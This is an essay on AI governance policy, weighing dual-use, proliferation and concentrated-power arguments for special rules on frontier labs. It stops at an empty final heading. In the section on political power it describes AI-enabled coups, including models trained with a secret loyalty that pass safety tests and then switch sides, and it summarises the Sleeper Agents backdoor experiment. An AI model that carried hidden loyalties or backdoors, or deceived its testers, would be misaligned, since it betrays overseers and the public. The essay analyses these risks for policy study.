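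The "deployment safety problem" is that safeguards fail. Labs train their models to refuse harmful requests, and users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. A harmful request may also look just like an innocent one, as when a propagandist asks for the same kind of persuasive writing that a company may want for its internal communications.

The "proliferation problem" arises because many more people can afford to misuse a model than to create one. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running it afterward cost far less. When Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on public websites within a week. Rivals also tended to match a new model within a year or two, and thieves could steal the weights before the developer released the model.

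The paper concluded that these problems make regulating frontier models "fundamentally different from the regulation of other software". The three problems alone don't justify so strong a claim. Web browsers also have flaws that nobody finds before release, criminals misuse them, and copies are everywhere. If frontier models are different, it is because they could do so much more harm. The paper said that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have abilities that posed severe risks to public safety, but it urged governments to prepare for models that could have them, through safety standards, reports to regulators and possibly licenses.

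### From the 2023 order to the 2026 proposals

President Biden took up much of this in October 2023. His Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

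- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in many kinds of target
- evading human control through deception

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. The order required the Commerce Department to make developers report their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of adversarial tests. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

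The 2023 order defined "dual-use" more narrowly than the word suggests. In export control, the word means useful for both civilian and military purposes, according to *Double-edged tech*, a brief from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The brief takes this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries. The order added the requirement of a serious risk. According to the brief, the EU's AI Act doesn't use the term for AI models at all.

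In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework built around four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The company chose these because it thinks frontier models could plausibly enable them in the near term, and that the harm would be severe and hard to reverse. Developers of the most capable models, including Anthropic, would have to test for all four, publish a summary of the results, let an independent evaluator review their risk assessments, and answer to a government agency. The framework offers several ways for the agency to block an unsafe model, one of which would require it to sue the developer and convince a judge.

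In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that every new technology has both beneficial and harmful uses. He writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form AI's risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed them. Anthropic went on to support disclosure laws. He thinks the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, have since made the danger definite enough to justify mandatory testing and a power to block releases, as with aircraft. He thinks the most powerful systems may one day resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", but he doesn't want to legislate for that yet.

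President Trump's order of June 2 treats cyber abilities as a protection as well as a threat. Under it, officials are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order also creates a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can work together to find and fix software flaws. The Congressional Research Service compares the order's approach to the Wassenaar controls on sensors, lasers and avionics. The comparison is loose, because those controls restrict exports, while under the order the government asks to see a model before it is released to American customers.

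### Why dual-use alone proves too much

A chemistry degree would help a student make medicines or a nerve agent. Encryption protects both bank transfers and drug smugglers' plans. Nobody proposes that universities assess catastrophic risk before teaching organic chemistry. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), a reply to Anderljung and colleagues, points out that computers, pens and paper are also dual-use, and that anyone may make them. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes a similar point about physics doctorates. A country with more physicists can build nuclear weapons more easily, but "we don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons".

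If dual-use were a sufficient ground for special rules, it would justify them for most of the economy. A defender needs further conditions that frontier models meet and chemistry courses don't. Four are implicit in the arguments above:

- Large marginal risk: one more chemistry course adds little in a world full of chemists and textbooks, so a technology that justifies special rules has to add much more.
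- Severe and irreversible harm: lawsuits and insurance can deal with many harms after the event, but they can't undo an epidemic.
- A well-placed developer: the developer can prevent the harm more effectively, or more cheaply, than users, victims or the police can.
- Few enough developers: the government can find and supervise most of those who could supply the dangerous ability.

A technology that meets only some of these conditions is a poor candidate. Kitchen knives can cause irreversible harm, but a knife manufacturer can't tell which buyers will use them to commit murder. The number of developers matters too. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) argues that controlling what people develop becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that it impedes good uses along with bad ones. The size of the marginal risk has to be judged from tests and incident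 records, and researchers disagree about whether it is large. A legislature that hasn't examined this evidence may know that the models are useful, but not how much risk they add.

### Whether developers can prevent the harm

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Defenders of rules for AI labs make a similar argument. A developer can test a model before release, secure the weights and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can also watch for misuse and close accounts. The most dangerous users are much harder to reach. Anderljung and colleagues note that criminals, terrorists and hostile states are harder to regulate than companies in safety-critical industries.

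Howard rejects this reasoning. He argues that a model is a mathematical function that turns one set of numbers into another, and that it can't harm anyone until somebody uses it. If a person does something bad with a general-purpose tool, the law usually punishes that person, not the toolmaker. He also thinks that no developer can make a general-purpose model safe, any more than a manufacturer could build a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. Developers could rule out misuse only by keeping the full model from the public and offering a restricted service instead, which he argues would give a few companies far more power than everyone else.

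A safety duty can be worthwhile even if no developer can guarantee safety. Carmakers have to fit seat belts, although they can't prevent every crash. Howard's claim that development is harmless in itself leaves out theft. A duty to secure the weights might stop a spy from copying an unreleased model, but a rule about how customers use the model would not. The comparison with toolmakers is also weaker for models that run on a lab's own servers, because the lab receives every request, whereas a pen manufacturer never sees what its customers write. Constantly monitoring those requests would, however, reduce customers' privacy.

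Howard's objection is most convincing where the harm depends on context. A lab can't tell from a request for a persuasive essay whether the user is a propagandist. Much less is lost when it refuses to give detailed instructions for making a virus more contagious, because few people have a legitimate need for them. Cyber abilities fall in between, since a hospital's security staff and an intruder look for the same flaws. The argument that developers are best placed to prevent harm therefore supports duties about biological weapons better than duties about disinformation.

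### Three precedents

Governments have restricted other dual-use technologies with very different results. The table applies the four conditions to three of them.

| Condition | Nuclear materials | Encryption exports in the 1990s | Gene synthesis screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | Very large, since a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium | Small, since strong encryption was available abroad | Potentially large, since made-to-order DNA spares an attacker difficult work |
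| Harm | Mass death | Mostly indirect, through hidden communications | In the worst case, an epidemic |
| Who can best prevent it | Those who produce and hold the material | Not the developer, who can't see what users encrypt | The supplier, who sees both the order and the customer |
| Number of suppliers | Few | Potentially anyone who can program | Fairly few companies, but benchtop machines may change that |

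Nuclear controls apply mainly to materials and equipment. Students can learn how fission works from an ordinary textbook, but an enrichment plant is large, expensive and hard to hide. Even so, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that control has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It attributes what success there has been to a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium.

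Encryption had no bottleneck where governments could control its spread. For much of the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition and readily allowed companies to export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered 128-bit encryption in the US and 40-bit encryption abroad. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

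Strong encryption spread anyway. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. In 2000 the government abandoned most of the export limits. The limits had given foreign customers worse security and put American companies at a disadvantage, without keeping encryption from anyone determined to have it.

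Gene synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send. To screen an order, a company compares the sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and checks who the customer is. Several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen orders voluntarily. Anthropic wants governments to require screening by all suppliers, and by manufacturers of benchtop machines that let a laboratory print its own DNA. This would barely affect most biologists, because few of them order anything dangerous.

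A lab that hosts an AI model is more like a gene synthesis company than like the publisher of an encryption program, because it sees each request and can refuse it. But screening text is harder than screening DNA, since no list of dangerous sentences exists to check requests against, and a user can split a project into innocent-looking questions.

Gene synthesis also offers some support to the case against special rules. Howard wants governments to protect sensitive equipment, such as benchtop DNA printers. Securing them all would be a big job, he says, but much smaller than restricting all the world's computers. If DNA screening worked everywhere, a model that explained how to build a virus would add less danger, and the biological case for special rules would be weaker. A similar checkpoint is hard to imagine for cyberattacks, because an attacker needs only a computer and an internet connection.

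### Whether control can work

AI Frontiers argues that access to AI is much harder to restrict than access to nuclear technology, because AI has no equivalent of uranium. Trained models are software, which people can copy indefinitely. The nearest equivalent to a scarce material is the advanced chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the best chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Supporters of an international nuclear-style agency therefore hope to control AI through its hardware. AI Frontiers doubts that such control would last, because smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

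Howard also worries that gamers around the world could pool their computers over the internet to train AI models, since games run on the same kind of processors. He concludes that a government serious about controlling training would have to monitor personal computers. That conclusion holds only if pooled home computers can produce a frontier model. He pointed to early experiments with decentralized training in 2023, but a project that trains a capable model over home connections may still fall far behind a lab with a large data center. If so, monitoring the data centers would be enough.

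One reply to the objection is that a developer can cut off access to a hosted model as long as the weights stay on its servers. The Commerce Department's June action against Anthropic required the company to suspend foreign users' access, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). No official could have withdrawn Pretty Good Privacy from foreign users this way. But cutting off one company's customers denies them a capability only until another supplier has it.

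A second reply is that delay has value even if control eventually fails. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner opposes trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, which she considers unrealistic and authoritarian. She prefers to use "adaptation buffers", the periods between an ability's first demonstration and its wide availability. A utility could use such a period to repair its software before attackers have an equally capable model. AI Frontiers comes close to this view when it describes export controls as a way to gain time and asks what governments should do with it. Half of the proposals in Anthropic's framework also concern resilience, including disease surveillance and faster software repairs, because Anthropic assumes that cyber abilities will spread well beyond the companies it wants to regulate.

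Toner's approach still gives governments a reason to treat frontier labs differently. Someone has to notice a new ability and warn the people it threatens, and the lab that built the model is usually the first that can. A duty to test and report can therefore be useful even if rivals catch up within months. But a license meant to keep an ability out of circulation permanently works only if the government can enforce it against almost every capable developer, including those in other countries.

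AI Frontiers rejects nuclear-style control of AI but recommends bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration as models for governing it. That agency keeps new drugs off the market until their makers have shown that they are safe and effective. Amodei's aviation model also requires tests before release. The two still disagree, since AI Frontiers prefers to work through existing institutions and rules for particular sectors. The comparison with nuclear weapons has distracted both sides from this disagreement, though whether AI resembles uranium has little bearing on it.

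### What consistency requires

A government that singles out frontier labs because their products are dual-use should explain why it treats other dual-use products differently. The hardest case is biological design tools, AI models that help scientists design molecules such as proteins. Many are far smaller than a frontier model, but narrow tools can be dangerous too. Anderljung and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

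The authors nevertheless left narrow models out of their proposal. They thought targeted rules would suit such models better, partly because it is easier to hold someone liable for deliberately building a dangerous tool. That reasoning covers a model built to find poisons, but not the dual-use problem, where someone takes a model built to design vaccines and uses it to design a more dangerous virus.

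President Biden's order set a reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The three state laws have no equivalent, since they cover only models that produce general output. Anthropic's proposed revenue and spending tests would also exclude a university group with a powerful biology model.

Biological design tools should be regulated differently from frontier models, but not ignored. Their users tend to be trained scientists, so the tools may do less for a novice, and many of their makers are small academic groups that a regulator would struggle to supervise. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recommends both a British regulator for the most advanced AI development and separate defensive measures against risks from biological design tools, which is more consistent than regulating only the labs. Compulsory DNA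 screening would help with the risks from both frontier models and design tools, provided that it could recognise newly designed sequences as well as known ones.

Sellers of hacking tools face some special rules. In 2013 the Wassenaar countries agreed to control exports of systems that deliver and operate intrusion software. In 2021 the US government restricted American exports to NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware. Within the United States, however, companies can sell software for testing network security without showing it to the government first. A defender of the June order could say that a frontier model finds flaws faster and in more kinds of software than these tools do, and that its seller has many more customers. But if a specialist company built a small model that was equally good at breaking into computers, that defense would no longer justify treating the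 two sellers differently. On paper, the order handles this case well, because its threshold depends on what an AI model can do and not on how large it is.

The dual-use argument is strongest for open-weight models. Anyone who has the weights can train away the model's refusals, and the publisher cannot monitor how people use the model or recall it, so the publisher can only prevent misuse before release. Yet export rules have tended to favor publication. The Wassenaar controls on software exclude anything "generally available to the public", as the Centre for Future Generations notes, so a developer could in principle escape them by giving a program to everyone. This exemption makes sense for software that adversaries can already obtain, but it is strange if publication gives them the dangerous ability.

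In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government keep the option for future models. Anderljung and colleagues had called open publication an important public good and suggested delaying it for potentially dangerous models, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the manufacturer fixes it.

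The dual-use argument implies that open and closed models of equal ability should face the same tests before release, and that a dangerous result should count more against publishing a model's weights than against offering closed access. But if a developer in another country has already published the weights of an equally capable model, blocking a domestic developer from doing the same would burden that developer and protect hardly anyone.

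## The case from concentrated power

The other common argument for treating AI labs differently is the fear that very few people will control a powerful ability, whereas rules against misuse try to keep a dangerous ability from most people. *Envisioning and governing AI in the public interest*, published by the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, names Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI as the corporations leading the change in AI. The first four were dominant technology companies before ChatGPT existed, so the complaint may not be about AI labs in particular.

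People who worry about "power concentration" may mean any of four things:

- Market power: a few companies control the chips, cloud computing and models that everyone else needs to build AI products.
- Dependence: so much of the economy relies on a few providers that the failure of one would do widespread damage.
- Political power: AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, so whoever controls it can rule without their cooperation.
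- Private rule: labs decide what millions of users may do, although nobody authorised them to.

A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. A lab that loses money and has strong competitors has little market power, but its chief executive could still misuse a model the public has never seen.

### Market power

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) describe the AI industry as a stack of four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. In their example, someone asked ChatGPT, an application, for a joke. ChatGPT used the GPT-4 model, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC manufactured. New applications appear constantly, but they all depend on a few companies in the lower layers.

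A cloud company that also develops models can charge rival labs more for computing, make them wait longer for scarce chips, or copy whatever its customers do well. Investors who expect this may not fund the rivals. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore argue that regulating the lower layers would increase innovation in the layers above, contrary to the usual view that regulation slows it.

Antitrust law already applies to all these companies, but the article argues that American courts have made it too hard to use. A plaintiff who accuses a company of selling below cost to drive out a competitor must show that the company was likely to recover its losses later. In Pacific Bell v. linkLine (2009), internet providers complained that AT&T charged them a high wholesale price for its lines while selling its own internet service cheaply. The Supreme Court held that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell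 them the lines, so it had no duty to price them fairly. Another doctrine would require a monopolist to share a facility that rivals need and can't copy, but the Court has never endorsed it. Cases also take years, and the companies with the best evidence may not want to bring them, for example because a lab rents all its computers from the cloud provider it would be suing.

Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules that apply in advance, and they borrow most of them from the law of railways and telephones:

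- Separation keeps a company out of a neighboring business. A 1906 statute barred railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake. A similar rule could bar cloud companies from developing models.
- Equal access lets a company stay in both businesses but makes it serve rivals on the same terms as its own divisions, at published prices.
- Interoperability makes it easier to switch. Phone companies must let customers keep their numbers, and a common technical interface would let a software developer replace an OpenAI model with one from Google without rewriting much code.
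- A public option, such as a cloud service run by the government, gives customers somewhere else to go.

They consider separation the easiest of these to enforce, because a regulator only has to check whether the company is in the forbidden business. An equal-access rule requires someone to compare prices and waiting times, or to rely on complaints from customers who may fear retaliation.

Little of this is a new kind of problem. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing before the current models existed, and the remedies for such dominance are older than computers. The labs also aren't the main targets of those remedies. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to treat the developers who build on their models fairly, but they would also gain from rules that restrained their suppliers of chips and computing. The EU's Digital Markets Act, as enacted in 2022, lists cloud computing among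 the services that can make a company a gatekeeper, but doesn't list AI models. The argument from market power supports extending such laws to whichever layer a company dominates, but gives no reason to regulate a lab for having trained a very large model.

The claim is also weaker for models than for the layers below them. Narechania and Sitaraman wrote in 2024 that the industry's structure was stable enough to regulate. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched or outperformed those of the American giants with a fraction of their resources, as Sitaraman acknowledged in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*. But a new competitor in models doesn't make chips or data centers less scarce. Narechania and Sitaraman had already warned in their 2024 article that open models would not end the oligopoly, since anyone who runs one still needs hardware, and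 large companies can profit from other people's free software. Amazon, for example, built a paid database service on the open-source program MongoDB.

### Dependence

A supplier can be indispensable even if it doesn't overcharge anyone. When an electricity company fails, hospitals and traffic lights fail with it, so the law requires utilities to keep serving their customers. The failure of a very large bank can bring down other banks that lent to it. Narechania and Sitaraman similarly call the concentrated parts of the AI stack "single points of failure".

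An insurer that has moved its claims handling onto one lab's model and let most of its claims staff go can't easily go back if the lab goes bankrupt or withdraws the model. If many insurers use the same model, they may all make the same mistake on the same day. Customers can also lose a service when the provider isn't at fault. The Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 because of a dispute in which customers had no part. Informal negotiations ended the restrictions within weeks, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart.

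The economy already depends on a few technology companies other than AI labs. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, which sells security software, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. AI may deepen this dependence if it replaces knowledge as well as equipment. An airline whose computers fail still employs people who know how to run an airline, but a company that has automated a whole department may have nobody left who knows how to do that department's work. Dependence on AI labs could therefore become different in kind from dependence on other technology firms, depending on how far companies go in replacing staff and how easily they can switch to another model.

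General law is already adapting to dependence on technology suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets financial supervisors oversee the technology companies that banks and insurers rely on most, whatever the technology. A supervisor could treat a model provider like a cloud company. Dependence is therefore a reason for duties such as giving notice before withdrawing a service and testing plans for a failure, and these duties should cover any supplier that important customers can't quickly replace. A lab with an extremely capable model but few business customers would not need such duties.

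### Political power

In August 1991, Communist hardliners detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into Moscow. A special unit of the KGB refused to storm the Russian parliament building, where the opposition had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days. Anyone who wants to take power by force has so far needed the help of many people, some of whom may refuse.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without persuading soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate. Once AI systems can do most of these people's work, the group would only have to control the systems. The paper describes three ways it could do so.

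A president could replace officers and civil servants with AI systems that openly obey him and have no conscience and no career to protect. Each replacement might look like an ordinary efficiency measure until too few people remained to refuse an unlawful order.

The systems might instead have a secret loyalty. Someone senior at a lab could train a model to serve him while it appeared to serve its customers. The model would pass its safety tests, the armed forces would install it in their equipment, and it would change sides when he told it to. If the lab used that model to help build the next one, the loyalty could carry over.

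A few insiders might also have much better AI than anyone else. Labs use their newest models internally before the public can. If one of these models is far better than others at hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion, executives or officials with exclusive access could run many copies of it and build up an advantage that outsiders don't notice in time.

An abstract of the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) lists three ways a group could seize power. In a military coup, the group turns existing armed forces against the government. In "self-built hard power", a private group creates its own AI-controlled forces. In "autocratisation", an elected leader uses AI to dismantle the checks on their power. A lab's executives could attempt the first two, but only someone already in office could attempt the third.

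Nobody has staged such a coup, and the argument depends on several conditions that may not all hold at once. AI would have to work with very little human help, in factories and on battlefields as well as on computers. Armed forces would have to trust it with weapons, and rivals would have to remain behind long enough for the coup to succeed. The concern about hidden loyalties has some experimental support. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. This trigger is much cruder than lasting loyalty to a person, but the result makes it hard to assume that ordinary training and testing would catch a hidden instruction.

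The power of AI labs differs in kind from that of older technology companies. Google could bury a news story and Meta could change what voters saw, but both needed large staffs to do anything ambitious. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company let it expire. A lab whose models do most of its work would have fewer employees who could object.

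General law offers little protection against a seizure of power before it happens. Treason and conspiracy are crimes everywhere, but police and prosecutors have to be willing and able to enforce the law against people who may already control the state. Antitrust law deals with mergers and competition, not with what a chief executive asks an unreleased model to do. California's SB 53 requires reports on internal use, which may cover a model with a secret loyalty, since a model that escapes its user's control can count as a catastrophic risk. The reports are poorly suited to cases where a model obediently helps its developer's executives gain power.

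The political claim therefore supports rules for frontier labs alone, with matching rules for the governments that use their models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want labs to forbid their models to assist with coups, audit them for secret loyalties, and share capabilities with several independent parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider, and to prevent any one official from commanding enough military AI to take over. Transparency about internal use would support all these measures. For example, a lab could tell a legislative committee which unreleased models it is running, who may use them without supervision, and what the largest share of its computing power is used for.

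### Private rule over users

*Automatic Authorities* (2024), by the philosopher Seth Lazar, is about a kind of power that labs exercise every day. Lazar separates "power to", the ability to get things done, from "power over", the ability to change what other people do or what happens to them. He measures power over others by its degree (how strongly it affects a person), its scope (how much of that person's life it touches) and its concentration (how many people are subject to it). A weak influence can matter if it reaches enough people. In an evenly divided election, a company that shifted each voter's opinion by a fraction of a percent could decide the result.

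Chatbots have this kind of power because they apply a lab's terms of service automatically. Someone who asks for a picture of a celebrity, or for a violent scene in a novel, may get a refusal with no real explanation and nobody to appeal to. Labs say they are aligning their models with human values. Lazar thinks this is partly true, but adds that "it also results in using the model to govern users".

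Many of these refusals serve a good purpose, such as keeping a chatbot from helping to make nerve gas, but Lazar thinks a good purpose isn't enough. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power*, a University of Toronto summary of his work, explains that power must also be used in the right way, which he calls procedural legitimacy. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, a note on another of his papers, adds a publicity requirement, which is that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it. It also matters who has the power. When a company's policy team bans fake images of real people, it lacks the electoral mandate a parliament would have.

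Whether a lab's refusals amount to government depends partly on scope, one of Lazar's measures. A newspaper rejects most of the letters it receives without giving reasons, and nobody calls that government. A chatbot that someone uses for crosswords is similar, because it has little scope and its refusals don't matter much. If the same assistant handles a person's job applications, medical questions and dealings with the tax office, its rules come much closer to law. Users can leave, but that achieves little if every leading lab refuses the same requests.

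Other technology companies already have this kind of power. Lazar's examples include Google's search rankings and the choices of Meta and TikTok about whose speech to amplify, and he criticizes theories of legitimate power for concentrating on the state and neglecting such companies. An AI assistant differs from a social network in degree. It may have more scope, and it works in private, so nobody else notices what it declined to say, whereas other people may notice that a post has disappeared. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to give reasons when they remove a user's post or suspend an account, and requires large ones to let the user complain. Those duties suit a chatbot's refusals poorly, because the user has published nothing, but a legislature could write equivalents. Lazar's argument supports them for any service that governs large numbers of people. The right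 basis for imposing them would be the number of users and how much they rely on the service, not the computing power that went into the model.

### Remedies that work against each other

Each claim calls for its own remedy, and a remedy for one usually does little about the others.

| Claim | Suitable remedy | Who should have the duty | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | Separation, equal access, interoperability | Dominant firms at any layer, especially in chips and cloud | What insiders do with an unreleased model |
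| Dependence | Notice before withdrawing a service, tested backup plans | Any supplier that critical customers can't quickly replace | Prices and unfair terms |
| Political power | Disclosure of internal use, loyalty audits, limits on government use | Frontier labs and the governments that use their models | A rival's difficulty in renting computers |
| Private rule | Published rules, reasons and appeals | Any service that governs many users | Users' lack of an alternative |

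Safety rules can also concentrate power by reducing the number of developers. Suppose a licensing scheme costs every lab $20 million a year. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a lab that earns $10 billion, and 20 percent for one that earns $100 million. The smaller lab may close or sell itself to the larger one, which would leave fewer companies in control of the technology. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that governments could keep out bad actors by licensing everyone who uses cloud services or models, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the compliance work might raise barriers to entry. The revenue test in the state laws avoids much of this problem by exempting small developers from the heavier duties. A revenue test is harder to defend in a rule against dangerous models, because a small lab could build such a model.

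In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) treats concentration as an advantage for regulators. He notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods under international nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. A government can therefore oversee all frontier AI development by monitoring a handful of firms. He suggests that regulators might eventually approve large training runs in advance, and that only developers who accept oversight could accumulate the necessary chips.

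Belfield expects this to exclude almost nobody, because by 2030 the largest training runs may cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which no start-up can raise. He concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms made that spending unnecessary. But DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its R1 system, according to Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026). That figure excludes spending before the final run, but it is a reason not to design a licensing scheme on the assumption that only giant companies will ever apply.

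Competition remedies can also make misuse easier. A cloud company with a strict duty to serve all customers equally would have to rent computers to a group it suspected of building malware. The law could allow the company to refuse on published safety grounds, with an outside body checking that safety was the real reason. Labs may also fear that warning each other about dangerous abilities will look like collusion, so Winter and Bullock want antitrust authorities to confirm that labs may share specified kinds of safety information. That permission should not extend to prices or market shares.

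The coup argument has a similar problem. If several independent parties have access to a lab's best model, no insider has a secret advantage, but the model could leak from any of them. Sharing it with a few vetted bodies is a better compromise than publishing the weights, because it still spreads the knowledge needed to notice an abuse. These bodies could include a legislature's technical staff, a court-appointed auditor and an allied government's testing institute.

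### Power in the hands of the state

The most serious objection to using special regulation against concentrated power is that an official who can block a model can also ask for something in return for approving it. States already have armies, police and courts, which no lab has. One of the threats that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe is an elected leader with AI that is loyal only to that leader. A rule that weakens the labs and strengthens the president could make that threat worse.

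The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes such a conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models for classified work but refused to let the government use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly objected. In the article's account, the underlying dispute was over who sets the limits. A company's refusal can protect citizens from their government, but the company has no more democratic authority to refuse the government than to refuse a user. A ban on AI surveillance would be more legitimate if it came from Congress, and it would then bind every supplier as well as the government.

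The objection is strongest against discretionary powers to approve or block, and weaker against duties to disclose. Requiring a lab to report its internal use of its models to a congressional committee as well as to an agency gives the president no new control over those models. A narrow law with published criteria and judicial review could even leave the executive with less power over the labs than it has now. The administration intervened against Anthropic in June without needing a new law. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call such measures "presidential regulation" and consider them less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation.

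Some in the industry would prefer less government involvement. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. But Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces statutes passed by Congress and answers to a government agency. An industry body without such statutes and oversight would add to private power, since the largest labs would write the rules for everyone else.

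### Nationalisation and a single project

The most extreme form of differential treatment is for the state to take over the labs. The Cairo Review distinguishes formal seizure from "soft" nationalisation, in which the labs remain private but lose control over important decisions. It predicts that the US would move in stages. Officials would first demand information, then make some training runs or releases conditional on their permission, and then draw the labs into classified work with priority access to chips and power. Formal seizure would come only if these steps failed or a crisis struck. The article lists four events that could push Washington towards nationalisation: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the labs, or a Chinese breakthrough.

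Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has argued that the US government should take over the development of transformative AI. As Winter and Bullock describe his proposal, the government would prohibit private work on the technology and put trillions of dollars into its own project, modeled on the Manhattan Project, from perhaps 2027 or 2028. The best argument for this is that no private company should decide alone how to use something so powerful. A public project could also end the race between labs, protect model weights at a few secure sites, and answer to elected officials.

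Belfield proposes a joint project of the US, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, and later absorb the remaining projects. He argues that it could be more legitimate, safer and less prone to misuse than a project run by large technology companies or by one country. More governments would have a say, and none could quietly turn the project into a national weapon.

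The coup argument counts heavily against a single project of either kind. If there were only one frontier developer, its leaders would have exclusive access to the most advanced systems by design, and no rival lab could test its claims or notice that it had stopped discussing a new ability. Military secrecy would make the problem worse. A defender can reply that the project's founders could build in checks, such as competing teams, auditors who report to the legislature, and a rule that several governments must consent before anyone uses the most dangerous systems. Belfield's gradual plan would at least let the partners try out these checks while other developers still existed. But requiring the partners' consent would constrain the US less if it held the chips and data centers and could continue without them.

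A president could not easily order the takeover of an AI lab alone. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment would also require the government to pay compensation, which could be enormous for the largest labs. The government could much more easily control labs without owning them. The Cairo Review argues that even China, which has far more power over its companies, prefers to steer private labs through procurement, computing resources and regulation, because a seizure might drive away the engineers who make them valuable.

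A government that wants a public presence in AI can also add a public provider while keeping the private ones. Narechania and Sitaraman propose a public cloud partly for this reason, and cite a supercomputer that Japan was building for its AI companies. A public lab could work the same way. It would need enough computing power and skilled staff to check what private labs claim about their models, but it would not need to produce the best model in the world.

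## The case against special rules for AI labs

Opponents of special rules for AI labs object for different reasons. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should regulate the uses of AI, because a developer often can't tell a harmful use from a harmless one. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, thinks the rules will protect the largest labs from competition. These objections can conflict, because rules about uses apply to companies of every kind, including the small ones that Sacks wants to protect.

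### Regulating uses instead of developers

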